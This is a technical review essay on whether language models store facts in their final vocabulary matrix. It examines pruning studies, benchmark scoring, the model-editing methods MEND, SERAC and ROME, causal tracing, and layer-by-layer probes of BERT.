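The hidden state is probably the most likely cause. If a few of its entries are much larger than the rest, small weights that multiply them could still have a large effect on the output. For example, a weight a tenth of the usual size that multiplies an entry fifty times the usual size contributes five times the usual amount, yet magnitude pruning would remove it among the first.

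Differences in weight size between rows could also contribute, because a single cut-off for the whole matrix zeroes more weights in rows where they are small. If one row's weights were half the usual size, 20% pruning would zero about 39% of them, and the typical error in that token's score would be 18% instead of 6.5%. Anyone with the model's weights and a few hundred hidden states could check both explanations by measuring the actual errors in the scores.

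Rounding the weights has an even milder effect than zeroing them. If weights follow a bell curve, storing them in 8 bits, with 256 evenly spaced levels across their whole range, gives a typical error of about 1% in a matrix of this size. This is consistent with the modest losses of the larger LaMini-Flan-T5 model when the researchers quantized all its linear layers.

The table leaves out row pruning because the norm predicts its effect poorly. If all rows have the same norm, removing 20% of them removes 20% of the squared norm, but all of the damage falls on a fifth of the tokens. How much this lowers a test score depends on whether the test requires those tokens.

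### What a yes/no test can detect

On BoolQ, a test that needs only two of them, most row pruning would have no effect at all. Suppose the test program compares the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and each is a single token. The log probability of "yes" is

log p(yes) = z_yes − log(e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^z_V),

where the sum runs over all *V* tokens in the vocabulary. This sum, the normaliser, is the same for "no", because both answers compete at the same position. When we subtract one log probability from the other it cancels:

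log p(yes) − log p(no) = z_yes − z_no.

The other 31,998 rows of Vicuna's matrix don't affect the choice. If pruning zeroed all of them, the model would be unable to write a sentence, but its BoolQ score would stay the same.

If pruning zeroed a random 20% of the rows, it would keep both of the rows that matter, those for "yes" and "no", about 64% of the time. If it zeroed only the row for "no", the model would answer "yes" whenever the score for "yes" was above zero. That would probably happen on nearly all questions or hardly any, since every prompt ends the same way and the scores are likely to be similar. If it zeroed both rows, every question would be a tie, and the program's rule for ties would decide the answer. Row pruning should therefore leave BoolQ accuracy either unchanged or close to the score for a constant answer, which is 62% for "yes" and 38% for "no".

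L1 pruning removes the rows with the smallest sums of absolute weights, so its effect depends on which tokens have small rows. If common words tend to have smaller rows than rare ones, pruning would remove the rows for "yes", "no" and "the" first, along with the most common answers on LAMA (the fill-in-the-blank test for encoder-only models). Modest sparsity could then do great damage while leaving most of the vocabulary intact. BERT's weights are public, so it would be easy to check this by comparing row size with word frequency.

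Zeroing columns always affects the comparison between the "yes" and "no" scores. For each column *j* that pruning removes, the difference between the two scores loses the term (w_yes,j − w_no,j) h_j. Under the baseline, 15% of Vicuna's BoolQ answers would flip at 20% sparsity, which would lower its accuracy to about 69%. The reported accuracy fell further, to around 62%.

A shift towards one answer could account for the difference. The errors are probably not random from question to question, although the baseline treats them that way. The standard prompt always ends with "Answer:", so the hidden states at that position are probably similar, as are the terms that pruning removes. If the intact model's "yes" logit minus its "no" logit ranged from −2 to +2 across the questions, and pruning added about 3 to each difference, the model would answer "yes" every time. It would then score exactly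 the majority rate, although it would still rank the questions almost as well as before.

We could detect such a shift from the scores alone, by subtracting the "no" score from the "yes" score for each question and checking whether the difference still tends to be larger when the correct answer is "yes". If it does, moving the threshold would restore most of the accuracy without changing any weights. If the model had lost what it needed to answer, the difference would separate the "yes" questions from the "no" questions no better than chance.

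The effect of row pruning is harder to predict on PIQA, the test of household knowledge, because its options are longer. The program adds up the log probabilities of the tokens in each option. In the example about turning an ice box into a cooler, the options have identical text and scores until one has "water" and the other "soda". At that word, only the rows for "water" and "soda" affect the comparison. After it, the texts differ, so the hidden states and normalisers also differ and no longer cancel. Row pruning could change the result there, but it would leave many comparisons nearly intact unless it removed common words.

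The models in the 2023 study fell to the majority rate, the accuracy they would get by always giving the most common answer. Pruning columns could have caused this drop, particularly if it shifted their output towards one answer. Losing the rows for a few very common words could also have caused it, but losing mostly rare tokens is very unlikely to have done so.

### What the 2023 study pruned, as far as the record goes

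In the charts of the workshop version of the study, Namburi and colleagues label the structured condition "Ln-Structured", which matches the name of a function in the programming library PyTorch. If they used that function, its required *dim* setting determined whether they removed rows or columns. PyTorch stores the weights of a linear layer with one row for each output, so for the vocabulary matrix a value of 0 removes tokens and a value of 1 removes dimensions of the hidden state. Neither version of the paper gives the value, so it is unknown whether they removed tokens or dimensions.

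It is also unclear what happened to the models that use the same matrix for the input embedding and the output layer. Masking the output layer may spare the input embedding, but PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.utils.prune* includes a function, *remove*, that makes the pruning permanent by overwriting the original weights with their masked values. In BERT the input embedding uses those same stored weights, so calling *remove* on the output layer would change the input embedding too. A programmer might well call it before saving a pruned model.

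The difference could be large. With row pruning, BERT would receive a vector of zeros, apart from added information such as word order, for every word in the prompt whose row was pruned. For example, a prompt about where Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born might lose the word "born". Column pruning would remove the same dimensions from every word's vector. It is unclear from the published description whether the researchers made the pruning permanent.

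### Deleting rare tokens from real models

Kwek and Yin (2025), in *COMPACT*, later removed rows on purpose, and far more than 20% of them. They wanted to shrink small models, in which the vocabulary takes up a large share of the weights. Their method deletes the rarest tokens and also narrows the feed-forward networks, but three of their settings kept the feed-forward networks at full width and so show the effect of removing rows alone.

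The method removes rare tokens by cutting off the end of the vocabulary list. The rarest tokens come last because the tokenizers in these models build the list by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of pieces. The method deletes each removed token's row from the input embedding and the vocabulary matrix, along with the tokenizer's rule for forming it. The tokenizer then spells rare words with smaller pieces. Unlike a token whose row is zeroed, a deleted token has no score, so it can't become the answer by default.

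| Model | Tokens kept | Rows removed | Average on seven tests, intact | Average after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.2-1B | 67,968 of 128,256 | 47% | 48.3% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 174,592 of 262,144 | 33% | 47.6% | 46.9% |
| Gemma 3-1B | 86,912 of 262,144 | 67% | 47.6% | 44.6% |

Random guessing would average 28.6% on these tests. Two of the seven, PIQA and Winogrande, also appear in the 2023 study. LLaMA 3.2-1B scored 2.6 points lower on PIQA and 1.0 lower on Winogrande after almost half of its rows were removed. Gemma, with two-thirds of its rows removed, fell from 74.8% to 70.0% on PIQA and stayed at 59.0% on Winogrande. Neither model was retrained. Both have tied weights, so these losses include the effect of the missing rows at the input.

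Removing a similar number of weights from elsewhere did more harm. In LLaMA 3.2-1B, deleting the rare-token rows removed about 124 million weights. ShortGPT, which removes whole transformer blocks, cut the same number but lowered the average to 40.0%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the model scored 36.6% when intact, 36.7% without the rows, and 23.4% without the blocks. Guessing would give 25%. The 2023 result would suggest that deleting the rows does more harm than deleting the blocks, although the models and methods differ.

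The MMLU result is weaker evidence about facts than it looks. In the usual version of the test, the model chooses among the letters A, B, C and D, so the normaliser cancels and only four rows of the vocabulary matrix matter. The method keeps those four tokens because they are common. Any drop in the MMLU score would have to come from the input side, where the tokenizer now splits rare words in the questions into smaller pieces.

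GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, is more demanding in this respect because the model has to write out a solution. Qwen 2.5-0.5B scored 34.9% intact and 26.3% after losing two-thirds of its vocabulary rows and under 3% of the width of its feed-forward networks. It kept about three-quarters of its accuracy even though each token it wrote had to outscore every other token left in the vocabulary. Arithmetic uses mostly digits and ordinary words, though, so a rare name would be a harder case.

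None of the seven tests separately covers facts whose answers are rare names, which deleting rare rows would be most likely to harm. Kwek and Yin also tried many combinations of settings at each size and kept the best, apparently judged on the same tests, which may inflate the scores slightly. Still, the results show that deleting a large, well-chosen part of a model's vocabulary matrix can have little effect on tasks like those in the 2023 study.

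### Controls that would separate lost facts from lost output

Suppose a pruned model fails to complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". It may have lost the link between the tower and Paris, or the ability to produce the word "Paris". We could tell these apart by giving it a task with the same answer but no fact to recall, such as "The password is Paris. The password is", which the intact model can solve by copying. If pruning made it fail both tasks, the simplest explanation would be damage to the output. If it could still copy "Paris" but no longer placed the tower there, the matrix might well have held part of the fact.

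A fair comparison would match each factual question with a copying question on which the intact model gives the correct token a similar lead over the next-highest-scoring token. Otherwise, copying may give "Paris" a lead of ten points where recall gives it a lead of two, and the same random error would make recall fail first.

Other researchers have compared recall of facts with the use of information in the prompt, though not for the vocabulary matrix in particular. *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models* (Jin, Clement and colleagues, 2024) measured both in models shrunk by pruning or by training smaller versions, and found that recall deteriorated first. *Compressing LLMs* (Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues) likewise reports that pruning can do harm at 25% to 30% sparsity, while models can still find information in the prompt at 50%. If pruning the vocabulary matrix destroyed both abilities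 together, its effect would differ from the damage pruning usually does.

One could also predict which questions the model should fail after row pruning. If the row for "Paris" is zeroed, the model should fail every question whose answer is "Paris", such as where the Eiffel Tower is, where the Louvre is, and what the capital of France is. It should still complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France", at least if the input embedding is intact and the model could do so before. This pattern would mean that the model had lost the ability to output a word. If it failed the Eiffel Tower question but still answered the Louvre question, that would be much better evidence that it had lost a fact.

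The same sparsity can remove 0.4% or 20% of a matrix's squared norm, depending on the pruning method. An experimenter comparing the vocabulary matrix with another matrix of the same size would therefore have to use the same method on both and check that it removed a similar share of the squared norm from each.

In Vicuna or Flan-T5, pruning the final dense layer doesn't change the hidden state, so putting the original matrix back is certain to restore every answer. Reading the answers from the hidden state this way wouldn't settle whether the layer stores facts. It would show only that the hidden state and the matrix together are enough to produce the answers, which we knew from the intact model.

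A classifier would be a more useful test if it had no chance to learn the fact itself. We could train a small one to recognise "Paris" from the hidden states of prompts about the Louvre and the French government, then try it on the Eiffel Tower. If it succeeded, the hidden state would probably contain a general representation of "Paris", and the vocabulary matrix would not need to store anything about the tower. If it failed, the hidden state might contain only "the tower" and "name of a city", with the matrix connecting the two. A failure would be less informative than a success, because the classifier might also fail if it was too simple or had too few examples.

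Finally, the experimenter could briefly retrain either the whole damaged model or only its vocabulary matrix. The retraining text would have to omit the tested facts. If the model recovered those facts anyway, the pruned weights can't have been the only ones that stored them.

Kwek and Yin found that recovery after pruning depended heavily on the text used for retraining. They pruned Qwen 2.5-0.5B heavily, which reduced its MMLU score from 47.3% to 25.5%, about the level of guessing. Retraining on 900 million tokens of educational web pages raised the score only to 25.8%. Retraining on the same amount of text written by the unpruned model raised it to 39.7%, even though much of that text was incoherent or repetitive. Such text seems a poor source of exam knowledge, so much of what the model needed had probably survived the pruning. But the pruning had removed 29% of the width of the feed-forward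 networks and two-thirds of the vocabulary, and the experiment doesn't show which of these losses the retraining repaired.

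## Editing facts: what MEND, SERAC and ROME changed, and what success proves

Namburi and colleagues relied on three model-editing papers, which present the methods MEND, SERAC and ROME. Editing a model means changing its answer to a particular question, for example after an election, without retraining it from scratch or changing its other answers. MEND changes weights in the last few transformer blocks, ROME changes weights in a middle block, and SERAC leaves the model's weights unchanged. Only MEND edits weights near the output, and its designers chose those blocks in advance.

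### MEND: a learned correction to the last blocks

A model trained in 2019 might still answer "Theresa May" when someone asks who the prime minister of the UK is. Fine-tuning tries to correct this by training the model a little further on that question with the answer "Boris Johnson". Training computes a gradient, which measures how the error would change if each weight increased, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. With a single example, this often goes wrong. The model may learn the answer for one wording but not for "Who is the UK PM?", or its answers to unrelated questions may change. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduced MEND (Model Editor Networks with Gradient Decomposition), which trains small networks to turn the raw gradient into a better update.

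The obstacle was size. A matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has a gradient of 100 million numbers. Even a simple linear network that took in all of them and produced a rank-1 update (explained below) would need two trillion weights of its own. MEND avoids this by using a regularity in the gradient. When a matrix *W* multiplies an input vector *u* at one token position, the gradient is

∇W = δuᵀ,

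where δ lists how fast the error rises with each entry of the output *Wu*. This follows from the chain rule. The weight in row *i* and column *j* affects only the *i*-th output, in proportion to *u_j*, so its gradient is δ_i u_j. If *u* is (1, 2) and δ is (3, −1), the gradient has the rows (3, 6) and (−1, −2). Every row is a multiple of *u*, which is what it means for a matrix to have rank 1. Since the two vectors determine the whole gradient, the editor network can read 20,000 numbers instead of 100 million.

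The editor network uses *u* and δ to compute two new vectors, *ũ* and δ̃, and the edited matrix is *W* − αδ̃ũᵀ, where α is a learned step size. MEND does this for each token and adds the updates together. Before training, the editor returns its input unchanged, which reproduces ordinary fine-tuning. Mitchell and colleagues then trained it on many example edits, using a loss with one term that is high if the edited model fails on a reworded version of the question and another that is high if its predictions for an unrelated input have changed.

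They edited the feed-forward networks in the last three blocks of BERT and the GPT-type models. In the encoder-decoder models T5 and BART, they edited those in the last two encoder blocks and the last two decoder blocks. Edit success in the table is the average accuracy on the edited input and its rewordings.

| Model | Blocks edited | What the edits changed | Edit success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | last 3 of 12 | true-or-false verdict on a claim | over 99% |
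| distilGPT-2 | last 3 of 6 | continuation of a Wikipedia passage | 86% |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | last 3 of 32 | continuation of a Wikipedia passage | 81% |
| GPT-J (6B) | last 3 of 28 | continuation of a Wikipedia passage | 88% |
| BART-base | last 2 of 6 in encoder and in decoder | answer to a question | 98% |
| T5-XL | last 2 of 24 in encoder and in decoder | answer to a question | 88% |
| T5-XXL | last 2 of 24 in encoder and in decoder | answer to a question | 89% |

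The edited blocks are not all close to the output. In distilGPT-2, they make up half the network. In the encoder-decoder models, half of the edited blocks are at the end of the encoder, and the whole decoder runs after them.

Only the edits to T5 and BART changed the answer to a factual question. For the GPT-type models, the target was ten tokens that distilGPT-2 had generated to continue a passage. For BERT, the target was a random verdict on a claim. In one example, the edited model has to classify as true the claim that Nepal borders France. This version of BERT is a classifier, so it needs no vocabulary matrix to produce a verdict.

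Mitchell and colleagues chose these feed-forward networks partly because Geva and colleagues had suggested that such networks hold high-level, human-readable concepts in the later blocks. As a check, they edited the attention matrices of the same blocks instead. Success fell from 88% to 54% in GPT-J and from 81% to 73% in GPT-Neo, and it also fell in both T5 models. They add that the feed-forward networks may do better simply because they contain most of the weights. All their experiments edited the last blocks, so the paper assumes that these are a good place to edit and doesn't test this by comparing them with earlier blocks.

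The edits also sometimes changed the model's answers about other facts. After an edit that made Opel the manufacturer of the Astra, T5-large still attributed the Mustang to Ford, but it also attributed the F-150 and the Golf to Opel, both of which it had got right before the edit.

### SERAC: edits outside the model

A year later, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, gave up changing the model's weights. Their new method, SERAC, puts three components around the original model. A memory holds each edit as text, such as "Where does Messi play? Paris Saint-Germain". A small network, the scope classifier, estimates for each stored edit the probability that it bears on a new question. A separate language model, the counterfactual model, answers the questions that an edit does bear on. If β is the highest of the classifier's probabilities, the rule is

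answer(x) = original model's answer to x, if β < 0.5;
answer(x) = counterfactual model's answer to x, given the best-matching edit, if β ≥ 0.5.

With the Messi edit in memory, "Is Messi at Barça?" goes to the counterfactual model, and "Why is the sky blue?" goes to the original one.

SERAC needs only the original model's tokenizer, and the same trained editor can work with several models. The original model still contains whatever it did about Messi, and deleting the edit from memory would bring the old answer back. SERAC would work equally well if the original model stored its facts in the first block, in the last block or evenly throughout, so its success is not evidence for any of these.

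Mitchell and colleagues remark that separate parts of a network may handle different inputs, but they don't say which parts. They give this possibility as a reason not to rely on gradients, and it is the closest they come to a claim about storage.

### Causal tracing: finding the states that carry a fact

Unlike the designers of MEND and SERAC, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, set out to discover where a model keeps its facts. They mainly studied GPT-2 XL, a decoder-only model with 48 blocks and 1.5 billion weights. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the model:

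1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in downtown", save every hidden state, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The probability of "Seattle" falls, because the model no longer has a clear signal of which building the sentence is about.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one position, after one block, put back the hidden state saved in the first run. Let the rest of the computation continue from there, and see how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

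The recovery in the third run is the indirect effect of that hidden state:

IE = P(Seattle, with noise and one state restored) − P(Seattle, with noise).

Repeating the third run for every position and every block produces a map of where restoring a single state helps most.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the noisy one, a drop they give as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one hidden state at the last token of the subject, after block 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, almost half of the drop. (A number in an appendix implies 6.5 points for what seems to be the same measurement.) They number the blocks from 0 to 47, so block 15 is about a third of the way up.

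Restoring states in the last blocks also had a large effect, but at the last position of the prompt. The vocabulary matrix receives only the final hidden state at that position, so restoring that state must fully restore the original prediction. The effect was therefore expected and is not evidence that facts are stored there.

To find out which modules were responsible, they restored the outputs of only the feed-forward networks or only the attention modules. Restoring a single module's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring blocks at a time. At the last subject token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the strongest window centred on block 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention had the larger effect, which peaked around block 32.

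A further test supported the role of the middle feed-forward networks. The researchers restored a hidden state at the last subject token but held the feed-forward outputs above it at their noisy values. States from the lowest blocks then lost their effect, while states from higher blocks kept most of theirs. The lower states had therefore depended on the feed-forward networks above them, while the higher states already contained the result. Holding the attention outputs at their noisy values instead produced no similar change. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle blocks recall properties of the subject, and that attention in higher blocks copies this information to the end of the prompt.

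The causal tracing map is coarse, since a window of ten blocks covers a fifth of the network, and the averages hide exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was part of "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric". When the model predicted where Madame de Montesson died, it seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than recall of a fact about her. Causal tracing finds the states that make the right answer more probable, whether through a stored fact or a good guess.

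### ROME: one new entry in a middle block

After identifying the middle feed-forward networks, Meng and colleagues tried to write a new fact into one of them using a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME treats the network's second matrix, *W*, as a memory that turns a key *k* into a value *v*, with *v = Wk*. The key is the list of activations *m₁* to *mₙ*, and the value is the network's whole output.

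Suppose we want to move the Space Needle to Paris. ROME first computes a key *k\** for the subject by averaging the activations at its last token over 50 short random texts that end in "The Space Needle". It then searches by gradient descent for a value *v\**. This is a vector that makes the model predict "Paris" when it replaces the network's output at that token, while hardly changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Finally, ROME changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

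Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*).

Here *C* summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text, estimated from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by *k\** confirms the formula, since the result is *Wk\** + (*v\** − *Wk\**), which is *v\**. For any other key *k*, the output shifts in the same direction by an amount proportional to (*C*⁻¹*k\**)ᵀ*k*, which is small when *k* has little in common with *k\**. The matrix in GPT-2 XL has about ten million weights, but two vectors with a total of 8,000 numbers specify the entire change.

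The researchers tested such edits on CounterFact, a dataset they built from 21,919 false statements. Each statement comes with reworded prompts, which should get the new answer, and prompts about similar subjects, whose answers should not change. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, for example, the model should still place the Louvre in Paris. The pruning experiment lacked this kind of check for damage to neighbouring facts.

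Meng and colleagues tried ROME at different tokens and blocks. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject in the middle blocks, and carried over to reworded prompts best at block 18. They took the match with their causal tracing results as confirmation that they had found where the model stores its facts. If they were right, the facts are in the middle of the network, and their paper is evidence against the claim that Namburi and colleagues cited it for.

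The edit itself is weaker evidence than the match suggests, because ROME finds *v\** by running a vector through all the later blocks and adjusting it until "Paris" comes out. Its success shows that some vector at block 18 leads to "Paris", not that the model had stored "Seattle" there.

### Do edits work best where tracing finds the fact?

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* compared averages: tracing effects and edits both did best in the middle blocks. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* instead made the comparison one fact at a time. The researchers took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and each block, they measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring blocks. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at block 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, and separately at eight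 other blocks from the first to the last. (They count from 1 to 28.) Their score for an edit is

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where *p* is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 2% to 51% scores 0.5.

Facts with a strong tracing effect at block 6 were no easier to edit there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was −0.13, and in most blocks it was close to zero. If tracing shows where a fact is, and a fact is easiest to overwrite where it is, the correlation should be positive. Across all blocks, the block ROME edited explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, tracing effects peaked in blocks 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet edits at block 6 had an average score of 99%.

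That success rate is also a reason for caution about the correlation. ROME averaged above 96% at every tested block except the last, so within most blocks there was hardly any variation for tracing to predict. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects the gap between the last block and the rest. But the link was still weak when the researchers scored the edits on reworded prompts, where results had more room to vary. There, the choice of block explained 28% of the variation, and tracing added only 2.4 percentage points. The researchers reached the same conclusion with fine-tuning instead of ROME, with GPT-2 XL, with a second dataset, and with the 74 facts whose tracing effects were confined to a few blocks.

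They also tried to erase facts by lowering the probability of the true answer without supplying a new one. This is a better test of storage, because an edit that inserts "Paris" can succeed by outweighing "Seattle", whereas erasing a fact would seem to require finding it. For erasure, tracing still added at most 0.3 points to the variation explained. It added the most, 3.2 points, on a task that closely imitated tracing, in which the edit had to make the model give the true answer despite noise on the subject.

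Meng and colleagues proposed that any of the middle blocks could store any fact equally well, not that each fact has its own block. If so, small differences in where the tracing effect peaks should not predict much about editing. This is a reasonable defense of causal tracing for the middle blocks, but it doesn't explain why ROME also scored above 96% at blocks 1 and 25 of 28.

A second reply is that tracing and editing test different things, and *Does Localization Inform Editing?* itself takes this view. Tracing identifies hidden states that carry information about the answer, while editing identifies places where changing the weights can alter the output. The tracing results could then be correct, but successful edits would not confirm them. That seems right, and it removes the support that Meng and colleagues drew from ROME's success at the traced blocks.

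ROME's poorer score at the last block doesn't show whether that block stores facts either. ROME writes its new vector at the last token of the subject, but the model predicts from the last token of the prompt. Attention in a later block has to carry the vector from one to the other, and no attention follows the last block. Unless the prompt ends with the subject, an edit there has almost no way to affect the output.

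### Why a late edit can work where the fact never was

The hidden state is a running total, so a later block can outweigh what earlier blocks added without removing it. Suppose the blocks before the edit give "Seattle" a 4-point lead over "Paris" in the final scores. If an edit near the output adds 7 points to "Paris" relative to "Seattle", "Paris" ends up 3 points ahead. The earlier blocks still contribute their 4 points to "Seattle", and "Seattle" will again score higher for any prompt that does not trigger the edit.

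*Does Localization Inform Editing?* offers much the same explanation for its results, that an edit in one block can override information from several others. The researchers leave this as a hypothesis and point out a difficulty. Later blocks depend on suitable input from earlier ones, so it should matter where new information enters the network.

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured how much the depth of an edit matters by training a 12-block model of the GPT-2 type and writing vectors into it at different depths. A vector written before the second block kept only about a tenth of its direction by the time it reached the vocabulary matrix, while one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. After an early edit, many blocks transform the hidden state or add to it. A late edit passes through only a few blocks, so it is easier to aim at a particular word.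 However, the last block preserved less than those just below it.

The same study shows that an edit can succeed in a place that did not store the fact beforehand. Oskin chose an association that the model did not have and wrote it into one spare unit of a feed-forward network. The target word rose from rank 578 to rank 1, and the model's loss on other text increased by only a quarter of one percent.

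The block that works best has also depended on the editing method. The table lists the blocks researchers chose for two models, with blocks numbered from zero.

| Method | GPT-2 XL (blocks 0–47) | GPT-J (blocks 0–27) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 18 | 5 |
| MEMIT and related methods | 13–17 | 3–8 |
| Fine-tuning one block | 1 | 21 |
| Fine-tuning one block, with a limit on each weight's change | 0 | 0 |
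| MEND | last few | 25–27 |

MEMIT, ROME's successor, can make thousands of edits at once and spreads each edit over several blocks. Meng and colleagues also searched for the best block to fine-tune. They chose one near the input in GPT-2 XL and one about three-quarters of the way up in GPT-J, largely because edits there did less harm to facts about similar subjects. The two models are unlikely to store their facts at such different depths, especially as causal tracing gave similar maps for both. The choice more likely reflects how fine-tuning interacts with each network.

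Later methods based on ROME have mostly continued to edit the lower and middle blocks. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, call this the mainstream approach and edit blocks 4 to 8 in both Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B. They justify the choice by citing the earlier finding that the feed-forward networks in these blocks begin the retrieval of a fact. Their experiments test ways to make 10,000 edits in a row without ruining the model, and do not compare these blocks with later ones.

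### Superficial edits

An edit is superficial if the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt but otherwise behaves as if the old fact were still true. Edits to late layers seem especially prone to this, because they change the output after most of the computation about the subject is done.

Meng and colleagues found this pattern when they used MEND on GPT-2 XL to change Pierre Curie's field to medicine. The edited model described Curie as an expert in medicine when prompted with one wording, but with another it wrote that he and Henri Becquerel had discovered the neutron. The edit also changed the field of an unrelated physicist, Robert Millikan, to medicine. When they made the edit with ROME instead, the model wrote that Curie worked with physicians and invented a vaccine, and Millikan's field stayed the same.

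An edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland produced a similar contrast. The model edited with MEND still mentioned the Statue of Liberty and Ellis Island in describing the island's surroundings, while the one edited with ROME mentioned Loch Lomond. The ROME edit may have changed what the later blocks computed about the island, or it may only have made Scottish words more likely whenever the island came up.

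In a second comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the late attention weights in block 33, where tracing had found attention to be most important at the end of the prompt. The edited model repeated the new fact for the original prompt but failed on rewordings, where ROME succeeded. The researchers concluded that feed-forward networks store the facts and late attention only helps choose the words.

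These comparisons don't isolate the effect of depth, because MEND and fine-tuning differ from ROME in more than the block they edit. On zsRE, a set of factual questions, ROME generalised less well to rewordings than a version of MEND trained on questions from the same dataset. So edits in the last blocks can generalise to new wordings if the editor's training rewards it. MEND worked less well when trained on CounterFact, and after its Liberty Island edit GPT-2 XL produced broken text. A fair test of depth would use the same method at every block and score it on rewordings, neighbouring facts and questions that depend on the edited fact.

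*Does Localization Inform Editing?* comes closer to such a test. To check whether edits disturbed other things the model associated with a subject, the researchers had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then measured how much less probable those descriptions became after an edit. Later blocks were generally better places to edit by this measure, although earlier blocks tended to do better on most others. We would expect this result if late edits change less about the subject, which helps when the goal is to change one property and keep the rest, but is a drawback when facts that depend on that property should change too.

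Edits in other parts of the network can be superficial too. Liu and colleagues used their improved version of MEMIT to make 1,000 successive edits to blocks 4 to 8 of Qwen3-8B. On CounterFact, the edited model gave the new answer to 98.8% of the original prompts but only 54.4% of the reworded ones. On zsRE the figures were 94.8% and 89.1%, so the gap depends heavily on the test. Some of the failures may come from interference between so many edits, but editing far from the output clearly doesn't guarantee that a change will carry over to reworded prompts.

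Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, found a related problem with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to a model's existing ones. Li applied LoRA to every block to teach models facts about individual users, such as the name of someone's cardiologist and the clinic where that doctor works. The models recalled the facts almost perfectly when asked directly, but did much worse on questions that required combining them, such as where the user should go for a heart check-up. In a base model without instruction training, the added facts made answers to these indirect questions worse for 85% of users. In models with instruction training, the answers improved on average, which Li attributes to the reasoning ability those models already had.

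## Layer-by-layer evidence from BERT-type models

Causal tracing suggests that GPT-type models store facts in their middle blocks. In BERT and other encoder-only models, three kinds of experiment suggest that the last blocks store them instead. Researchers have read out answers after each block, searched for single neurons that make the right answer more likely, and compared edits at different depths. Only the first kind also provides evidence about the vocabulary matrix, because it replaces that matrix with newly trained ones.

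### Reading out an answer after every block

BERT's output head uses only the last block's hidden state. In *BERTnesia*, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2020) trained a separate head for each of BERT-base's 12 blocks, so that they could get answers from earlier blocks too. Each head has the same design as the original, with its own vocabulary matrix and about 24 million weights. The researchers froze the rest of BERT and trained each head to fill in masked words in WikiText-2, a two-million-token sample of Wikipedia. They then tested every head on the LAMA questions.

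Accuracy rose steadily with depth and grew fastest after block 8. It doubled in the last block alone for nearly 15% of the 41 relation types in T-REx, the largest part of LAMA. The heads predicted a place's official language correctly only after the last two blocks.

Some answers ranked first after an earlier block but not after the last one. The head after block 10 completed "Rocky Balboa was born in" with "Philadelphia", but after the last block that word ranked 26th. The table compares the questions that the last head answers correctly with those that at least one head answers correctly.

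| Part of LAMA | Last block | Any block | Share of correct answers missing from the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx | 29% | 34% | 15% |
| Google-RE | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| ConceptNet | 15% | 21% | 29% |
| SQuAD | 13% | 20% | 35% |

(The shares come from the rounded scores. The researchers give 18% for T-REx.)

Wallat and colleagues conclude that the intermediate blocks contain knowledge that the last one lacks. But the "any block" scores are probably too generous, because they seem to allow twelve attempts at each question. If BERT gives two cities similar probabilities, some heads will predict each one. In a stricter comparison, which averages over all the questions about a relation, only three of the 41 relation types (7%) did significantly better at an earlier block than at the last. So for most relations, the last block is the best place to read the answer.

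### Whether a new head can learn the answers

A head with 24 million weights might learn facts itself. Cao and colleagues call this the main weakness of probes that add parameters, because a good score could come from facts stored in the model or facts learned by the probe.

The heads are unlikely to have learned many facts from WikiText-2, which is too small to contain most of them. In an extended version of the study, Wallat, Singh and Anand (2021) searched for LAMA facts in the passages of SQuAD, which come from about 500 Wikipedia articles. They found the subject and answer together for only 0.5% of the facts in Google-RE and 11% in T-REx. BERT also learns such facts slowly. When they trained the whole model once on the Google-RE sentences, and then on the other parts of LAMA, its Google-RE accuracy rose only from 10% to 11%. After ten rounds it reached 96%.

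The early heads had the same size and training text as the later ones but scored much lower, so a head can't supply the answers without the blocks below it.

Each head started as a copy of BERT's pretrained head, so it might still hold facts from pretraining, stored in the vocabulary matrix as links between subjects and answers. The researchers therefore also tried heads that started from random weights. Such a head was trained on only two million tokens, so it can't contain many links of its own, and any facts it recovers must come almost entirely from the hidden state.

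The two versions of the study give different results. In the first, Wallat and colleagues report that random heads did about as well in the early and middle blocks but worse in the last few. In the second, they report no significant difference, except that random heads took longer to train. If the second is right, the vocabulary matrix stores few of BERT's facts. Even if the first is right, the matrix need not store facts, because the random heads may have had too little training data. Masking 15% of two million tokens gives about 310,000 training examples per pass, or about ten for each token in the vocabulary, and far fewer for rare ones. A random head might therefore fail because it never learned the row for "Philadelphia", whatever the hidden state contained. Comparing the two kinds of head on common and rare answers would separate these explanations.

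### What fine-tuning removes

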